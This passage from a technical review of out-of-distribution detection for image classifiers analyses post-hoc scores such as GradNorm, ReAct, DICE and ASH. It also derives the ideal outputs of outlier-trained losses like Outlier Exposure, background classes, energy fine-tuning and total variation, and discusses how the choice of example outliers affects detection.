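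*CORE* (2026) also starts from the feature information missing from the logits, and it too combines a confidence score with a residual. Its residual is orthogonal to the part of the features that the classifier uses. The argument about lost directions holds only when there are more features than classes. A Vision Transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes generally loses no information in going from features to logits. Its energy score still reduces the 1,000 logits to one number, which may be why adding a residual helps there too, though by much less.

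### GradNorm as a product of two known scores

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of a gradient. GradNorm takes the KL divergence from the softmax output to the uniform distribution u, computes its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, and sums the absolute values of the entries. This sum should be larger for in-distribution inputs.

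The gradient has a simple form. Up to a constant, the KL divergence is

KL(u ‖ p̂) = LSE(x) − (1/K) Σ_k f_k(x)

The derivative of LSE with respect to logit f_k is p̂(k|x), so

∂KL/∂f_k = p̂(k|x) − 1/K

The weight that connects feature z_j to class k affects only f_k, at rate z_j, so its gradient is z_j (p̂(k|x) − 1/K). The sum of absolute values then factors:

s(x) = Σ_j Σ_k |z_j| · |p̂(k|x) − 1/K| = ‖z‖₁ · ‖p̂ − u‖₁

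GradNorm is therefore the L1 norm of the features times the L1 distance of the softmax output from uniform. Computing it takes no backpropagation.

The second factor is closely related to the maximum softmax probability. The probabilities' differences from 1/K sum to zero, so the L1 distance is twice the sum of the positive differences. If only the top class has a probability above 1/K, the distance is 2(p̂_max − 1/K), which ranks inputs in the same order as p̂_max. With ten classes, the distance is 1.62 when the top probability is 0.91 and the others are 0.01 each, and it can never exceed 1.8. The distance therefore varies little among confidently classified inputs, and their ranking depends mostly on the feature norm.

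The product of the two factors detects outliers better than either factor alone. On BiT, the mean AUROC over four ImageNet outlier sets was 74.7% for the feature norm, 81.7% for the distance from uniform and 86.3% for the product. FPR95 was 71.0%, 73.2% and 54.7%, respectively. But the product doesn't estimate anything new. The distance from uniform is a function of the class probabilities, and nobody has derived a link between the feature norm and p(i|x) without strong assumptions.

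The factorization also explains one of the paper's ablation results. When Huang and colleagues replaced the uniform target with the predicted class, detection became much worse, with FPR95 on the SUN scenes rising by 48 points. With the predicted class as the target, the gradient's L1 norm is ‖z‖₁ · 2(1 − p̂_max). A familiar input raises the first factor and lowers the second, so the two changes have opposite effects on the score.

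### Changing the features before scoring

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the term "score-enhancing" for methods that alter a network's activations and then apply an existing output score. Clipping is the simplest. *ReAct* (2021) replaces each feature with

z̄_j = min(z_j, c)

and computes the logits from z̄ in the usual way. The threshold c is a percentile of in-distribution activations, so at the 90th percentile, 90% of them lie below it. The motivation is that outliers often produce abnormally large activations in a few features. Suppose a class has weight 1 on each of four features, an in-distribution input has features (3, 3, 2, 0) and an outlier has (8, 0, 0, 0). Both logits are 8. Clipping at 3 leaves the first at 8 and lowers the second to 3.

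Clipping can help scores that don't use logits. When Sun and colleagues added it to nearest neighbours on ImageNet, mean FPR95 fell from 38.5% to 26.5%. But on RepVGG, a convolutional network, Wang and colleagues found that clipping at the 99th percentile lowered the energy score's mean AUROC from 76.4% to 49.1%, slightly worse than guessing. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), a thesis with a chapter on ReAct, claims that the method generalizes well across architectures, but the RepVGG result is an exception.

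DICE (Sun and Li, 2021) ranks the last layer's weights by how much they contribute to the output, keeps the largest contributors and sets the rest to zero. Sun and Li prove that this lowers the variance of the output on outliers. To see how that could help, suppose a logit is the sum of 100 independent contributions, each with variance 1. Ten are higher by 1 on average for in-distribution inputs than for outliers, and the other 90 have the same average for both. The gap in the average logit is 10 and the standard deviation is also 10, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 if the sums are normal. Keeping only the ten useful contributions reduces the standard deviation to 3.2 and raises the AUROC to 0.99. The benefit depends on discarding the uninformative weights, which DICE has to choose without seeing any outliers.

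DICE uses the same mask and ReAct the same threshold for every input, but ASH chooses which activations to remove separately for each input. According to *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), ASH removes a large share of the activations, lightly adjusts the rest and works best with the energy score. A later method, Scale, only rescales the features. If we ignore the biases, multiplying an input's features by a(x) multiplies all its logits by a(x). This is the same as applying softmax with an input-specific temperature of 1/a(x). The rescaling adds information from the features to the output score, much as GradNorm does by multiplication.

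None of these changes alters what the final score is meant to estimate. The energy score or softmax probability is still computed from the network's logits and interpreted the same way, but that interpretation is less justified. The last layer learned its weights on unmodified features, so its outputs on clipped or pruned features are no longer the class probabilities that training aimed for. A system can avoid any loss of classification accuracy by predicting the class from the original features and using the modified ones only for detection.

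*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines when we should expect a change to the representation to improve the ranking. The definition of AUROC gives a partial answer. The change must correct the order of more pairs of in-distribution inputs and outliers than it reverses. Whether it does depends on the outliers, so reducing variance or making the distribution of in-distribution scores look cleaner can't guarantee a better ranking.

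### Adding a feature score to an output score

ViM and GradNorm both combine features with outputs, and their results suggest that feature-based and output-based scores make different mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this with Hybrid-Add, a deliberately simple method that puts the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability on a common scale and adds them. On textures, the sum beat both components for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage over the better component, and ViM did not consistently beat the single scores either.

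This is less encouraging than Wang and colleagues' results, where ViM had the best mean AUROC on both networks in the table. The comparisons use different networks and outlier sets, and a quarter of Wang and colleagues' average comes from textures, where the residual is most useful.

In theory, the Mahalanobis score already includes the top class probability, so adding a softmax score counts it twice. Adding it can still improve detection, because the Gaussian model and the trained last layer estimate that probability separately, and the density term otherwise outweighs it. But the logits are computed from the features, so if an outlier has the same features as an in-distribution image, both scores and their sum are the same for the two inputs.

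## Training with example outliers, and what the trained detectors estimate

If an outlier has the same features as an in-distribution image, no score computed from those features can separate them. Training on example outliers can teach the network features that differ between the two. The example outliers are also samples from an out-distribution, so the network can learn p(i|x) itself, at least for outliers like the ones it trains on.

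### Four losses

Each method below has one loss for in-distribution images and another for example outliers. Unless stated otherwise, the total loss is the average of the first plus λ times the average of the second.

A binary discriminator is the classifier described earlier, which ignores the class labels and outputs only q(x). Its loss is −log q(x) for an in-distribution image and −log(1 − q(x)) for an outlier.

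A background class is an extra class, number K + 1, that serves as the label of every outlier. The network then trains with ordinary cross-entropy:

−log p̂(y|x) for an image of class y

−log p̂(K+1|x) for an outlier

*An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* uses 1 − p̂(K+1|x) as the score. Its loss has no λ to tune, which amounts to setting λ = 1. Earlier papers had argued against an extra class, partly because it forces all outliers into one region of feature space. However, the extra class worked well in experiments on images and text.

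Outlier Exposure keeps the original K classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier:

−log p̂(y|x) for an image of class y

−(1/K) Σ_k log p̂(k|x) for an outlier

The score is the maximum softmax probability. They fine-tuned trained image classifiers for ten epochs with λ = 0.5, which lowered mean FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. (They count outliers as positive, so these are shares of in-distribution images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers.)

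Energy fine-tuning keeps the classifier's cross-entropy loss and adds a penalty on the energy E(x) = −LSE(x), where LSE is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² for an in-distribution image

max(0, m_out − E(x))² for an outlier

The margins m_in and m_out are constants, with m_in below m_out. Liu and colleagues set them to −23 and −5 for CIFAR-10. In terms of the energy score, −E(x), the penalty applies to CIFAR-10 images that score below 23 and outliers that score above 5. They also tried a single penalty on the difference between the two groups' energies, but the energies themselves did not settle. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 relative to the classification loss. This weight plays a different role from λ because it applies equally to both penalty terms.

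### The ideal solutions

At an input x, the in-distribution loss has weight p(x|i) and the outlier loss has weight λp(x|o). Treating λ as the odds of meeting an outlier, dividing both weights by their sum gives p(i|x) and 1 − p(i|x). The best output for the binary discriminator is then q(x) = p(i|x), as derived earlier.

For the background class, the expected loss at x is

−Σ_k p(i|x) p(k|x,i) log p̂(k|x) − (1 − p(i|x)) log p̂(K+1|x)

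where the sum runs over the K known classes. The weights in front of the logarithms add up to one, so this is the cross-entropy between two probability distributions. It is smallest when the two are equal:

p̂(k|x) = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) for a known class k

p̂(K+1|x) = 1 − p(i|x)

The same argument works for Outlier Exposure. Collecting the terms for each class gives an expected loss of −Σ_k t_k log p̂(k|x), with

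t_k = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

These weights also add up to one, so the ideal network outputs p̂(k|x) = t_k. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers (Theorem 2). This output is a mixture of the class probabilities and the uniform distribution, and the uniform distribution's share is the probability that x is an outlier.

Energy fine-tuning has two parts that seem to compete for the same logits. But adding a constant to every logit changes the energy without changing the class probabilities, so the network can minimise both parts at once. The class probabilities become p(k|x,i), as in an ordinary classifier. For an energy E between the margins, the expected penalty is

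p(i|x) (E − m_in)² + (1 − p(i|x)) (m_out − E)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives E = p(i|x) m_in + (1 − p(i|x)) m_out, a weighted average of the margins. The ideal energy score is therefore

−E = p(i|x) (m_out − m_in) − m_out

This is Theorem 3. With the CIFAR-10 margins, the score is 5 + 18 p(i|x), which rises strictly with p(i|x), so the score is equivalent to the binary discriminator's output. The derivation assumes that p(i|x) is strictly between 0 and 1. If p(i|x) equals 1, for instance, any energy at or below m_in is equally good.

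Ordinary training does not determine the constant that can be added to every logit without changing the softmax probabilities, so a post-hoc energy score has no fixed meaning. Fine-tuning with example outliers does determine the constant, but the resulting score estimates p(i|x), the probability that input x is in-distribution. Liu and colleagues interpret the score as input density, which would be right only if the example outliers were uniform noise.

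### Three scores

Write m for the top class probability, the largest p(y|x,i) over the known classes. The ideal networks give three scores:

s1 = p(i|x)

s2 = p(i|x) · m

s3 = p(i|x) · (m − 1/K) + 1/K

The binary discriminator and energy fine-tuning give s1. A background class gives s1 if the score is 1 − p̂(K+1|x), and s2 if the score is the largest probability among the known classes. Outlier Exposure gives s3.

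By the equivalence theorem, s1, s2 and s3 are interchangeable only if they rank all inputs in the same order. Three inputs to a ten-class network show that they don't. Input A might be a clear photograph of a dog, B a CIFAR-10 photograph too blurred to identify, and C a sharp photograph of a wolf.

| Input | In-distribution probability | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.936 |
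| B | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.448 |

A ranks highest under all three scores, tied with B under s1. B scores far above C under s1 and barely above it under s2, but below it under s3. Subtracting 1/K increases the penalty for class uncertainty. B's top class probability is 43% of A's, but only 36% after subtracting 0.1 from each. The effect shrinks as the number of classes grows. With K = 100 and the same probabilities, s3 would be 0.400 for B and 0.394 for C, the same order as under s2.

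If test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, s1 is the best score for detection, and C should rank below B. A developer who also wants to avoid wrong labels may prefer s2, because the product p(i|x) · m is the probability that x is in-distribution and its most likely label is correct. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, including m also makes the score depend less on the choice of training outliers.

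Changing the mixing rate λ can change how s2 and s3 rank inputs, but not how s1 ranks them. The probabilities in the table assume λ = 1. Halving λ raises p(i|x) to 0.974 for B and 0.571 for C, and s2 then ranks C above B, by 0.554 to 0.409. Doubling λ lowers the probabilities to 0.905 and 0.25, and s3 then ranks B above C, by 0.39 to 0.32. When λ is close to zero, p(i|x) is close to 1 for almost every input that is at all plausible under the in-distribution, so s2 and s3 rank these inputs by m.

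Bitterwolf and colleagues varied λ for Outlier Exposure between 0.1 and 2, using OpenImages as the example outliers. As λ increased, FPR95 rose steadily from 48.4% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as test outliers. On CIFAR-100 with the house numbers of SVHN as test outliers, it fell steadily from 70.3% to 37.0%. These results fit the theory if class confidence is more useful for near outliers and the in-distribution probability for far ones, although λ also affects which features the network learns.

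### Coins and poker chips

A network's K outputs are not always enough to determine both p(i|x) and m. Suppose a ten-class Outlier Exposure network gives 0.55 to one class and 0.05 to each of the others. The input could be certainly in-distribution, with a top class probability of 0.55. It could also have an even chance of being an outlier and certainly belong to the top class if it is not one, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 is also 0.55. A background class would distinguish these cases, because its probability would be 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

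Bitterwolf and colleagues construct an example in which this loss of information makes detection fail. The task is to classify photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. Each coin has a national side, which identifies the country, and a common side, which is the same for all countries. Half of the training photographs of each country show the common side. The example outliers are poker chips, which look nothing like coins.

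For a photograph of the common side, every country is equally likely, so m = 1/K and the first term of s3 vanishes. The score is then 1/K even if the network assigns probability 1 to the image being a coin. For a poker chip, p(i|x) = 0, so s3 is also 1/K. (The paper's appendix misprints this case, giving a discriminator output of 1 and a score of 1 for the chips.) The national sides score 1, so half of the coins rank above the chips and the other half tie with them, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The detector must accept every poker chip to accept 95% of the coins, so FPR95 is 100%.

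More training would not help, because the loss is the same for both kinds of photograph. The cross-entropy loss for a common side, averaged over the countries, is −(1/K) Σ_k log p̂(k|x), which is the outlier loss.

Both s1 and s2 separate coins from chips perfectly in the ideal case, but the margin for s2 is small. With 20 countries, s2 is 0.05 for a common side and 0 for a chip. If a real network gave a chip a background probability of 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on one country, the chip would score higher on s2 than the common sides.

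Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when the developer knows little about future outliers. They recommend implementing it with either a background class or a discriminator combined with a classifier. They leave open whether s2 is ever fundamentally worse than s3.

### The controlled comparison

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues reported a mean FPR95 of 3.3% for energy fine-tuning and 8.5% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.6% and 58.1%. *An Effective Baseline* reported an FPR95 of 9.3% for its background class and 57.5% for Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 against LSUN scenes, with outliers as the positive class, but it took the Outlier Exposure figure from the earlier paper. These differences can come from the loss, the score or the details of training.

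To isolate the cause, Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages as the example outliers and the same Wide ResNet, 100-epoch schedule and data augmentation for all methods except a Mahalanobis baseline, which uses published networks. Energy fine-tuning is a partial exception, because they fine-tuned the plain classifier for only ten epochs. They also trained a "shared" network, in which a binary discriminator and an ordinary classifier have separate outputs and losses but share every layer except the last. Its outputs can be combined into s2 or s3.

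The table shows FPR95 in percent. The rows for the plain classifier and energy fine-tuning come from one run each, and the other rows are means of five runs. The averages cover seven outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

| Detector | Score | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: SVHN | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: average | CIFAR-100: SVHN | CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
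| Plain classifier | m | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | s1 | 18.6 | 10.4 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 39.5 | 92.8 |
| Background class | s1 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 73.0 | 31.1 | 11.9 | 93.9 |
| Shared network | s1 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 77.2 | 32.2 | 13.4 | 95.1 |
| Background class | s2 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 40.1 | 83.4 |
| Shared network | s2 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 57.1 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 83.3 |
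| Background class | s3 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 55.3 | 35.6 | 40.3 | 83.4 |
| Shared network | s3 | 16.4 | 9.1 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 83.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | s3 | 15.5 | 11.4 | 54.4 | 35.2 | 45.3 | 83.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the results depend more on the score than on the loss. The s1 detectors average between 18.6% and 20.5%, and the s2 and s3 detectors between 15.5% and 16.4%. For detectors with repeated runs, the standard deviation of the average is at most 0.6 points, so the gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. A background-class network scored with s3 performs much like Outlier Exposure, as Theorem 2 suggests, although the two use different training targets for outliers.

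The choice between s2 and s3 makes almost no difference here. On any one network, their averages differ by about 0.1 points, probably because pairs like B and C are too rare in these datasets to matter.

On SVHN, the background class and the shared network do better with s1 than with s2 or s3, but energy fine-tuning has no such advantage. All the s1 detectors do worse than the others on the near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, they accept 66% to 77% of CIFAR-100 images, more than the 60% that the plain classifier accepts without outlier training. A discriminator only has to learn what distinguishes CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and CIFAR-100 may look more like CIFAR-10, since both come from 80 Million Tiny Images. When the training outliers also come from that collection, the difference nearly disappears. The background class then accepts 24.8% of CIFAR-100 images with s1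 and 24.1% with s2.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also average the results over five settings. Four of them pair CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as training data with OpenImages or 80 Million Tiny Images as example outliers. The fifth trains a ResNet-50 on nine broad animal classes from ImageNet and uses the remaining ImageNet classes as example outliers.

| Detector | Score | Mean FPR95 over five settings (%) |
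|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | m | 60.83 |
| Outlier Exposure | s3 | 19.53 |
| Background class | s1 | 19.29 |
| Background class | s2 | 19.58 |
| Background class | s3 | 19.62 |
| Shared network | s1 | 18.89 |
| Shared network | s2 | 18.35 |
| Shared network | s3 | 18.38 |

The detectors that use example outliers fall between 18.35% and 19.62%, while the plain classifier is more than 40 points worse. This is good evidence that training on outliers matters much more than the choice among these losses.

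The averages make the scores look more alike than they are, though. In the single OpenImages runs that enter the average, the background class does 2.3 points worse with s1 than with s2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points better on CIFAR-100, so the differences nearly cancel. Many of the outlier sets are also so easy that they don't distinguish the methods. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the outlier-trained detectors accept almost none of the LSUN classrooms or the two kinds of noise. The comparison with 80 Million Tiny Images is less controlled because its plain and Outlier Exposure networks are published ones.

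The five-setting average does not include energy fine-tuning, but we can check its reported advantage a second time using the networks that Liu and colleagues published. On Bitterwolf and colleagues' test sets, these networks had a mean FPR95 of 9.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.3% and 34.9% for the published Outlier Exposure networks. The large gains in the original paper do not appear with these outliers and networks. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues compared their method with a fine-tuned version of Outlier Exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training with outliers from the start can work better than fine-tuning.

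### Shared and separate training

The shared network raises a further question, because in theory the discriminator and the classifier could just as well be two separate networks. The ideal values of p(i|x) and p(y|x,i) do not depend on whether they come from one network or two. In practice, separate networks do worse. These are mean FPR95 figures from single runs with OpenImages outliers:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
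|---|---|---|
| Separate discriminator, s1 | 23.5 | 32.5 |
| Shared discriminator, s1 | 19.6 | 31.9 |
| Separate discriminator and plain classifier, s3 | 21.4 | 41.9 |
| Shared discriminator and plain classifier, s3 | 16.0 | 33.4 |
| Shared discriminator and shared classifier, s3 | 16.1 | 33.1 |

Replacing the shared classifier with the plain one barely changes the combined score, so the improvement comes mainly from the discriminator. On CIFAR-100, however, the two discriminators perform almost equally well on their own (32.5% and 31.9%) but differ by 8.5 points when each is combined with the same plain classifier.

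This can happen because s3 uses the value of p(i|x), while s1 uses only its ranking. If a discriminator gives 0.9999 to CIFAR-100 images and 0.99 to house numbers, it ranks them perfectly, but multiplying the classifier's confidence by either value barely changes it, so that confidence determines the order. The separate discriminator may be overconfident in this way. On SVHN, it accepts only 14.3% of house numbers by itself, but the combined score accepts 69.4%, close to the plain classifier's 75.5%. Using s2 or s3 therefore requires a discriminator with reasonably accurate probabilities as well as a good AUROC.

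The shared classifier also benefits on CIFAR-10, even though its own loss includes no outliers. Over five runs, its confidence alone gives a mean FPR95 of 33%, compared with 53% for the single plain classifier. Learning to recognise outliers seems to improve the shared features.

Separate outputs have another practical advantage, because the discriminator can also learn from in-distribution images without class labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels of only a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images and used the rest as unlabelled in-distribution data. Outlier Exposure, which could use only the labelled images, had a mean FPR95 of 86.4% and a classification accuracy of 72.5%. The shared network, scored with s3, had a mean FPR95 of 30.3% and an accuracy of 86.7%. The two methods have the same ideal score, but the shared network had ten times as many in-distribution images to learn from.

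### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalences hold at the ideal solution, which real networks only approximate. The table shows how much this matters for the four ways of estimating s1, giving AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Values for the background class and the shared discriminator are means of five runs, and the others are from single runs.

| Estimate of s1 | OpenImages test images | CIFAR-100 |
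|---|---|---|
| Separate discriminator | 100.0 | 58.6 |
| Shared discriminator | 100.0 | 67.8 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 99.5 | 76.9 |
| Background class | 100.0 | 78.0 |

If all four methods had learned the ideal s1, their AUROCs would be the same within each column. They are nearly the same on new images from OpenImages, which supplied the training outliers, but differ by up to 19 points on CIFAR-100. The equivalence therefore describes what the methods are trained to estimate. It predicts their behaviour well on familiar kinds of outliers, but not which method will generalise best to new kinds.

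Even a perfect estimate of s1 would be perfect only for the training outliers. If the test outliers come from a different distribution, the density ratio changes, and none of the three scores is guaranteed to be the best. This is why s2 and s3 can do better than s1 on CIFAR-10 in the controlled comparison without contradicting the result that s1 is optimal.

### A test on total variation

A 2026 method makes it possible to check whether the two quantities also account for a loss that Bitterwolf and colleagues did not analyse. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, start from pairs of an image x and a label y, where example outliers have the label K + 1. Their network learns a function T(x,y) with values between −½ and ½. Training maximises

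E[T(x,y)] over real pairs − E[T(x,y)] over pairs with a randomly drawn label

The highest achievable value is the total variation distance between the real and shuffled pairs, which measures how strongly image and label depend on each other. The detection score is T for the classifier's predicted label minus the average of T over all K + 1 labels, weighted by how often each label occurs.

The paper doesn't derive the ideal solution, but it follows directly from the objective. At each pair, T is multiplied by p(x)[p(y|x) − p(y)]. The best choice is therefore T = ½ wherever x makes the label more likely than it is on average, and T = −½ wherever x makes it less likely. In their experiments, the in-distribution has a weight of one half. If the K known classes are equally common, then

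T(x,k) = ½ for a known class k when p(i|x) p(k|x,i) > 1/(2K)

T(x,K+1) = ½ when p(i|x) < ½

and both are −½ in the opposite cases. Let n be the number of known classes for which T = ½, and let the predicted label be the most likely class. The ideal score is then

1 − n/(2K) if p(i|x) > ½

½ − n/(2K) if p(i|x) < ½ and n is at least 1

−½ if p(i|x) < ½ and n = 0

With ten classes, input A scores 0.95 and input C scores 0.45. Input B scores between 0.50 and 0.90, depending on how the other 58% of its class probability is spread, so B always ranks above C. A clear outlier scores −0.5.

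The score is built from p(i|x) and the class probabilities, as we would expect from Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis. But it is not equivalent to s1, s2 or s3, because it changes only in steps. For example, two inputs with m = 0.98 and in-distribution probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both score 0.95. The score also depends, through n, on class probabilities below the top one. Real networks can output values between −½ and ½, which may provide a finer ranking, but nothing in the ideal solution implies that this ranking is right.

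Despite its coarse target, the method does well in the paper's experiments. On CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, its mean FPR95 is 41.6%, compared with 57.6% for a binary classifier. On ImageNet with a Vision Transformer, it is 30.0%, compared with 45.6%. A binary classifier's ideal logit is the log-odds that x is in-distribution, so Ma and colleagues are wrong to explain the advantage partly by saying that its logits lack a probabilistic interpretation. A more obvious difference is that the binary classifier does not use the class labels.

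The paper also tests other measures of dependence in place of total variation, and the results show that class labels cannot be the whole explanation. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal T(x,y) is log[p(y|x)/p(y)] plus a constant. For the most likely of K equally common classes, this ranks inputs exactly as s2 does, so it retains more information than the total-variation solution. But its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 52.9%, more than 11 points higher than with total variation. The advantage of total variation must therefore come from how finite networks learn. For example, Ma and colleagues point out that small-batch estimates of the Kullback–Leibler objective are biased, while those of total variation are not.

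The choice of outliers explains much of the largest reported gain. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, Ma and colleagues report an FPR95 of 24.9%, against 47.6% for a variant of energy fine-tuning called Balanced Energy. But their method also trained on scrambled images, made by cutting training images into small blocks and rearranging them. The comparison looks different when both methods use the same outliers:

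| Example outliers | Balanced Energy: FPR95 / AUROC | Total variation: FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 47.6 / 91.4 | 44.5 / 91.0 |
| The same plus scrambled images | 32.5 / 93.2 | 24.9 / 93.9 |

Adding scrambled images improves Balanced Energy by 15 points. With equal data, total variation keeps a 3 to 8 point advantage in FPR95, and without the scrambled images it has a slightly lower AUROC. The paper does not report variation between runs for these figures. It also does not include a background-class network trained on the same outliers and scored with s2, which would be the most direct test of the loss. That network would have the same class labels and images, and its ideal score would use the same two quantities without reducing them to steps.

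## Choosing the example outliers

Adding scrambled images to the example outliers lowered Balanced Energy's FPR95 by 15 points without any change to the loss. The outliers matter this much because the network estimates the in-distribution probability p(i|x), which depends on the density ratio p(x|i) / p(x|o), and only the example outliers provide information about p(x|o). Two networks with the same architecture, training images and loss will therefore estimate different functions if they are trained with different outliers.

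Bitterwolf and colleagues trace many of the differences between methods to the choice of example outliers. Density scores implicitly use uniform noise as outliers, while Outlier Exposure uses a stand-in for all natural images. A bad choice can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier one-dimensional example when the actual outliers lay on the opposite side from the assumed ones.

A broad set of example outliers gives some protection. Suppose a share w of them follows the distribution of the outliers the detector will meet later. The training density p(x|o) is then at least w times the density of the future outliers at every x, so if w is above zero, the learned ratio is at most 1/w times the correct one. If w is 1%, an outlier whose correct ratio is 0.0001 gets a learned ratio of at most 0.01, which is still low.

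### Large sets of natural images

Using a large, varied collection of photographs as outliers requires the least knowledge of future inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR or SVHN, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of 32 × 32 pictures scraped from the web. Those pictures were too small for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet or Places365, so for these they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. For text they used Wikipedia articles. They removed pictures from each image set that overlapped with the training or test data.

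Outlier Exposure lowered the mean false positive rate at 95% detection of outliers (FPR95) from 66.3% to 14.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 63.5% to 28.2% on Places365. On newsgroup posts, the false positive rate at 90% detection of outliers fell from 42.4% to 4.9%. The example outliers did not have to look like the test outliers. A house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs also became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs.

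The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset after Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu pointed out offensive images in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues switched to OpenImages, shrinking its about nine million photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, but they don't think the field has settled on a good replacement. They agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that an outlier set should be large, consist mainly of natural images and cover many kinds of content. Size may matter less than variety, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that a small fraction of 80 Million Tiny Images was enough.

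The outliers also must not differ from the training images in some trivial way. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a discriminator trained on two sets that were resized with different interpolation methods. It reaches 100% training accuracy by detecting the resizing, but fails on every other outlier set. Detecting the resizing already brings the loss near zero, so the discriminator learns nothing about content.

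To test a poor choice, they also trained CIFAR-10 networks with SVHN's house numbers as the only outliers. The table shows FPR95 in percent for single runs. In the second column, the score is the top class probability m of a published classifier trained without outliers. The other columns use scores from the shared network, first s1, the in-distribution probability, and then s2, the product of s1 and m.

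| Test outliers | No example outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | OpenImages | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9 | 24.7 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 58.8 | 77.0 / 60.8 |
| OpenImages | 66.4 | 25.6 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 85.2 / 66.5 |
| LSUN classrooms | 52.7 | 1.7 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 55.0 |
| CelebA faces | 83.8 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 79.7 |
| Uniform noise | 75.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

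The discriminator trained on SVHN rejects every house number in the test set, but on classrooms it does worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 37.3%. Neither CIFAR-10 nor SVHN contains classrooms, so the loss does not constrain the output for them. Scoring with s2 returns the results on photographs to about those of the classifier trained without outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that class confidence usually helps when the example outliers are far from the test outliers. That holds in three of their four comparisons of s1 with s2, but the background-class network on CIFAR-10 does better with s1 (a mean FPR95 of 54.3%, against 63.0% with s2).

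80 Million Tiny Images has a large advantage on CIFAR-100, but both CIFAR sets come from that collection. A developer with a new dataset may not have outliers that share a source with the training images.

Splitting one dataset by class is another way to get outliers from the same source. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiment with nine animal classes from ImageNet, the shared discriminator accepted 10.1% of flower photographs and 0.04% of car photographs, while a plain classifier accepted 60.1% and 73.2%.

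Everyday photographs are less useful as outliers in specialised fields. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images are "not very informative" as outliers for MVTec-AD, a set of images of manufactured products and their defects. One would expect this from the ratio, because a network can separate metal parts from beaches without learning what a scratch looks like.

For a specialized task such as classifying skin diseases, a developer needs example outliers from the same field. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a 2021 skin-disease classifier by Abhijit Guha Roy and colleagues, who used images of additional diseases as example outliers and tested on yet other diseases. Guha Roy's group kept the outliers' disease labels and summed the probabilities of all the outlier classes, which worked much better than using a single outlier class. Both versions have the same ideal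 in-distribution probability, so the improvement presumably comes from features that the finer labels help the network learn.

### Mining hard outliers

Most images in a large collection are easy to tell from the training data and soon contribute almost nothing to the loss, so mining selects those that are still hard for the current network to distinguish. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, a 2020 method by Yi Li and Nuno Vasconcelos resamples the outliers in a similar way and gets comparable detection from a smaller set. NTOM, a 2021 method, trains a background class on outliers of a chosen difficulty, and its variant ATOM also perturbs them adversarially.

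Mining changes the out-distribution as well as the compute needed for training. If an outlier x has a relative chance w(x) of being in the mined set, the ideal network learns the ratio r(x)/w(x), up to a constant. Mining favors hard outliers, which resemble the training data, so w tends to rise with r, and this shrinks the differences between scores. If two inputs have ratios of 4 and 1, and mining is eight times as likely to keep outliers like the first, the learned ratios are proportional to 0.5 and 1, and the ranking reverses. The change may still be worthwhile if future outliers resemble the hard ones.

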